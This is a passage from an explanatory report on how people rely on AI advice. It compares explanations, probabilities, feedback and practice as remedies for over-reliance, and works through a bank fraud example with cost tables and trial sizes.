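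In Cohen and colleagues' experiment with 27 people, explanations raised average confidence from 3.6 to 3.8 but did not change accuracy. In their larger puzzle experiment, participants who saw explanations from a language model corrected 16% of its errors, while those who saw probabilities corrected 38%, though the difference could be due to chance.

Explanations worked much better for logic questions from a law school admission test. Cohen and colleagues divided 80 people into four groups and gave each person ten questions, six of which ChatGPT-5 had answered correctly.

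| What participants saw | Agreed when the AI was right | Corrected the AI when it was wrong | Total correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 63% | 28% | 49% |
| Answer and probabilities | 55% | 35% | 47% |
| Answer and an expert's explanation | 68% | 36% | 56% |
| Answer and the AI's explanation | 89% | 48% | 73% |

The AI's explanation helped people accept more of its right answers and correct more of its wrong ones. With the explanation, people did better than the AI alone but still failed to correct more than half of its errors.

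The two tasks may have given such different results because their explanations took different amounts of effort to check. A reader can compare each step of a written argument with the text of a logic question, whereas checking a written account of a visual puzzle may be as hard as solving it. But the experiments also used different AI models, and ChatGPT-5 may have given better explanations. Each group had only 20 people, so other researchers should repeat the logic experiment before designers rely on its results.

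### Reliability figures, practice and feedback

Some users misjudge an aid's reliability, and the easiest remedy is to tell them the true figure. In *A Systematic Review on Fostering Appropriate Trust in Human-AI Interaction*, Mehrotra, Degachi and colleagues (2024) describe two experiments with different results. Bauhs and Cooke (1994) found that information about an expert system helped people judge its reliability but had little effect on their willingness to take its advice. Wang and colleagues (2008) found that people who knew the reliability of a combat identification aid relied on it more than people who did not. An average figure may correct users' overall level of trust, but it can't show them which answers to doubt.

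Practice with known errors could teach people when to doubt an AI's advice, if the errors follow a pattern. It can also discourage them from relying on the AI. In an experiment by He, Bharos and Gadiraju (2024), people practised debugging an AI. Raees and Papangelis classify the experiment as having a negative influence on appropriate reliance and list it under "poor impression", which suggests that studying the AI's faults first led people to underrate it.

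A realistic set of practice cases contains few errors. To show doctors ten bleeds that the scan program missed, a hospital would need about 2,000 cleared scans. If the hospital instead showed them ten missed bleeds among 20 scans, they might conclude that the program is wrong half the time. In the mammogram study, ten correct suggestions in a row had the opposite effect and gave radiologists too good an impression of the advice. The hospital could avoid both problems by stating the true error rate and using the practice cases only to show which kinds of patients the program tends to get wrong.

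Feedback on real cases lets people correct their beliefs. *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* cites a study by Rechkemmer and Yin in which an AI's observed accuracy affected whether people accepted its advice more than its stated confidence did. Since a doctor may never hear of the bleeds missed among her own patients, the hospital could send every doctor a regular summary of all missed bleeds and the kinds of patients involved. Even immediate feedback isn't a complete remedy. When Shaw and Nave told people the result after each puzzle, wrong advice still lowered their accuracy.

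### Why counting studies does not rank the remedies

Raees and Papangelis's review of 22 studies lists 7 positive influences on appropriate reliance, 5 negative ones and 6 with no explicit effect. The positive influences include cognitive forcing, second opinions and explanations that set out a logical deduction. Those with no explicit effect include explanations by example, explanations that show which features mattered, and displays of uncertainty. These groupings alone may not justify concluding that cognitive forcing works and displays don't.

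The count can't support that conclusion. The categories overlap, so Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), for example, appears both as a positive result for cognitive forcing and as a null result for explanations by example. The negative list also includes task difficulty and participants' knowledge of the subject, which aren't remedies. The list of common methods gives only one study for displays of uncertainty and one for cognitive forcing.

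A count also leaves out the size of each effect and what the researchers compared each method with. A study with too few participants may find no significant effect even if the method works. The studies also measured appropriate reliance in different ways. To rank the methods, researchers would need to test them on the same task, with the same aid and measures.

### Choosing a remedy for one aid

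An assessor can still make a sensible choice for a particular aid. Suppose a fraud program is right about 90% of payments. As before, a wrong decision costs $100, and a $6 phone call catches 80% of errors. A call prevents an average loss of $8, so the bank could justify making one for every payment.

But the program also produces a confidence score that the analysts never see. Of every 1,000 payments, it scores 800 at 97.5% and 200 at 60%, and in past cases it has been right at those rates. A call is worth $2 for a high-scoring payment and $32 for a low-scoring one, so the analysts should make calls only for the 200 low-scoring payments. They now make calls for 100 payments, with no preference for the low-scoring ones.

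Before choosing a remedy, the assessor should ask the analysts how likely they think the program is to be right about each of several sample payments. If they say 90% for all of them, they don't know which answers are doubtful, and the bank should try showing them the score. If they can already pick out the doubtful payments but accept the program's answers from habit, a prompt that appears only on those payments is better. If they don't phone because they have to meet an hourly target, the bank should change the target.

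If the analysts don't know which answers are doubtful, the bank randomly chooses half of the analysts to see a message on low-scoring payments: "The program is wrong about 40% of payments like this one." Before and after the message is introduced, the assessor records how often analysts in both groups accept right and wrong answers, how many calls they make about high- and low-scoring payments, how long they take, and how satisfied they are. She has to investigate a random sample of payments, including blocked ones, to find out which answers were right. She shouldn't ask analysts for a first answer unless they normally give one.

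The table shows possible results for 1,000 payments, of which the program is right about 900.

| | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Calls | Cost of errors and calls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the change | 891 of 900 | 88 of 100 | 100 | $10,300 |
| The message works | 891 of 900 | 45 of 100 | 180 | $6,480 |
| The message fails | 819 of 900 | 80 of 100 | 200 | $17,300 |
| Analysts phone about all low-scoring payments and follow the program on the rest | 900 of 900 | 36 of 100 | 200 | $4,800 |

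If the message fails in this way, analysts accept 8% fewer of the wrong answers and 8% fewer of the right ones. They have become warier of the program without learning when to doubt it, but anyone who measured only over-reliance would see an improvement. The bank should therefore decide in advance that the message has failed if the total cost doesn't fall, whatever happens to over-reliance, trust scores or satisfaction. It should also measure again after several months, since people may stop noticing the message.

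If the message fails, the bank could require a call about every low-scoring payment. On these figures, that would cost less than the message would even if it succeeded. The bank might still try the message first, because it leaves analysts free to use what they know about a customer. A fixed rule also depends heavily on the scores staying accurate, so the bank would have to retest them after every software update.

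The trial has to include enough of the program's errors. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 88% to 80% in the share of wrong answers that analysts accept, the bank needs about 330 wrong answers, or 3,300 payments, in each group. It needs more if analysts differ greatly. The same trial of the scan program, which misses 5 bleeds per 1,000 cleared patients, would need about 66,000 cleared patients in each group. A hospital would have to use stored scans with known misses instead, and doctors may check those differently because no patient is at risk.
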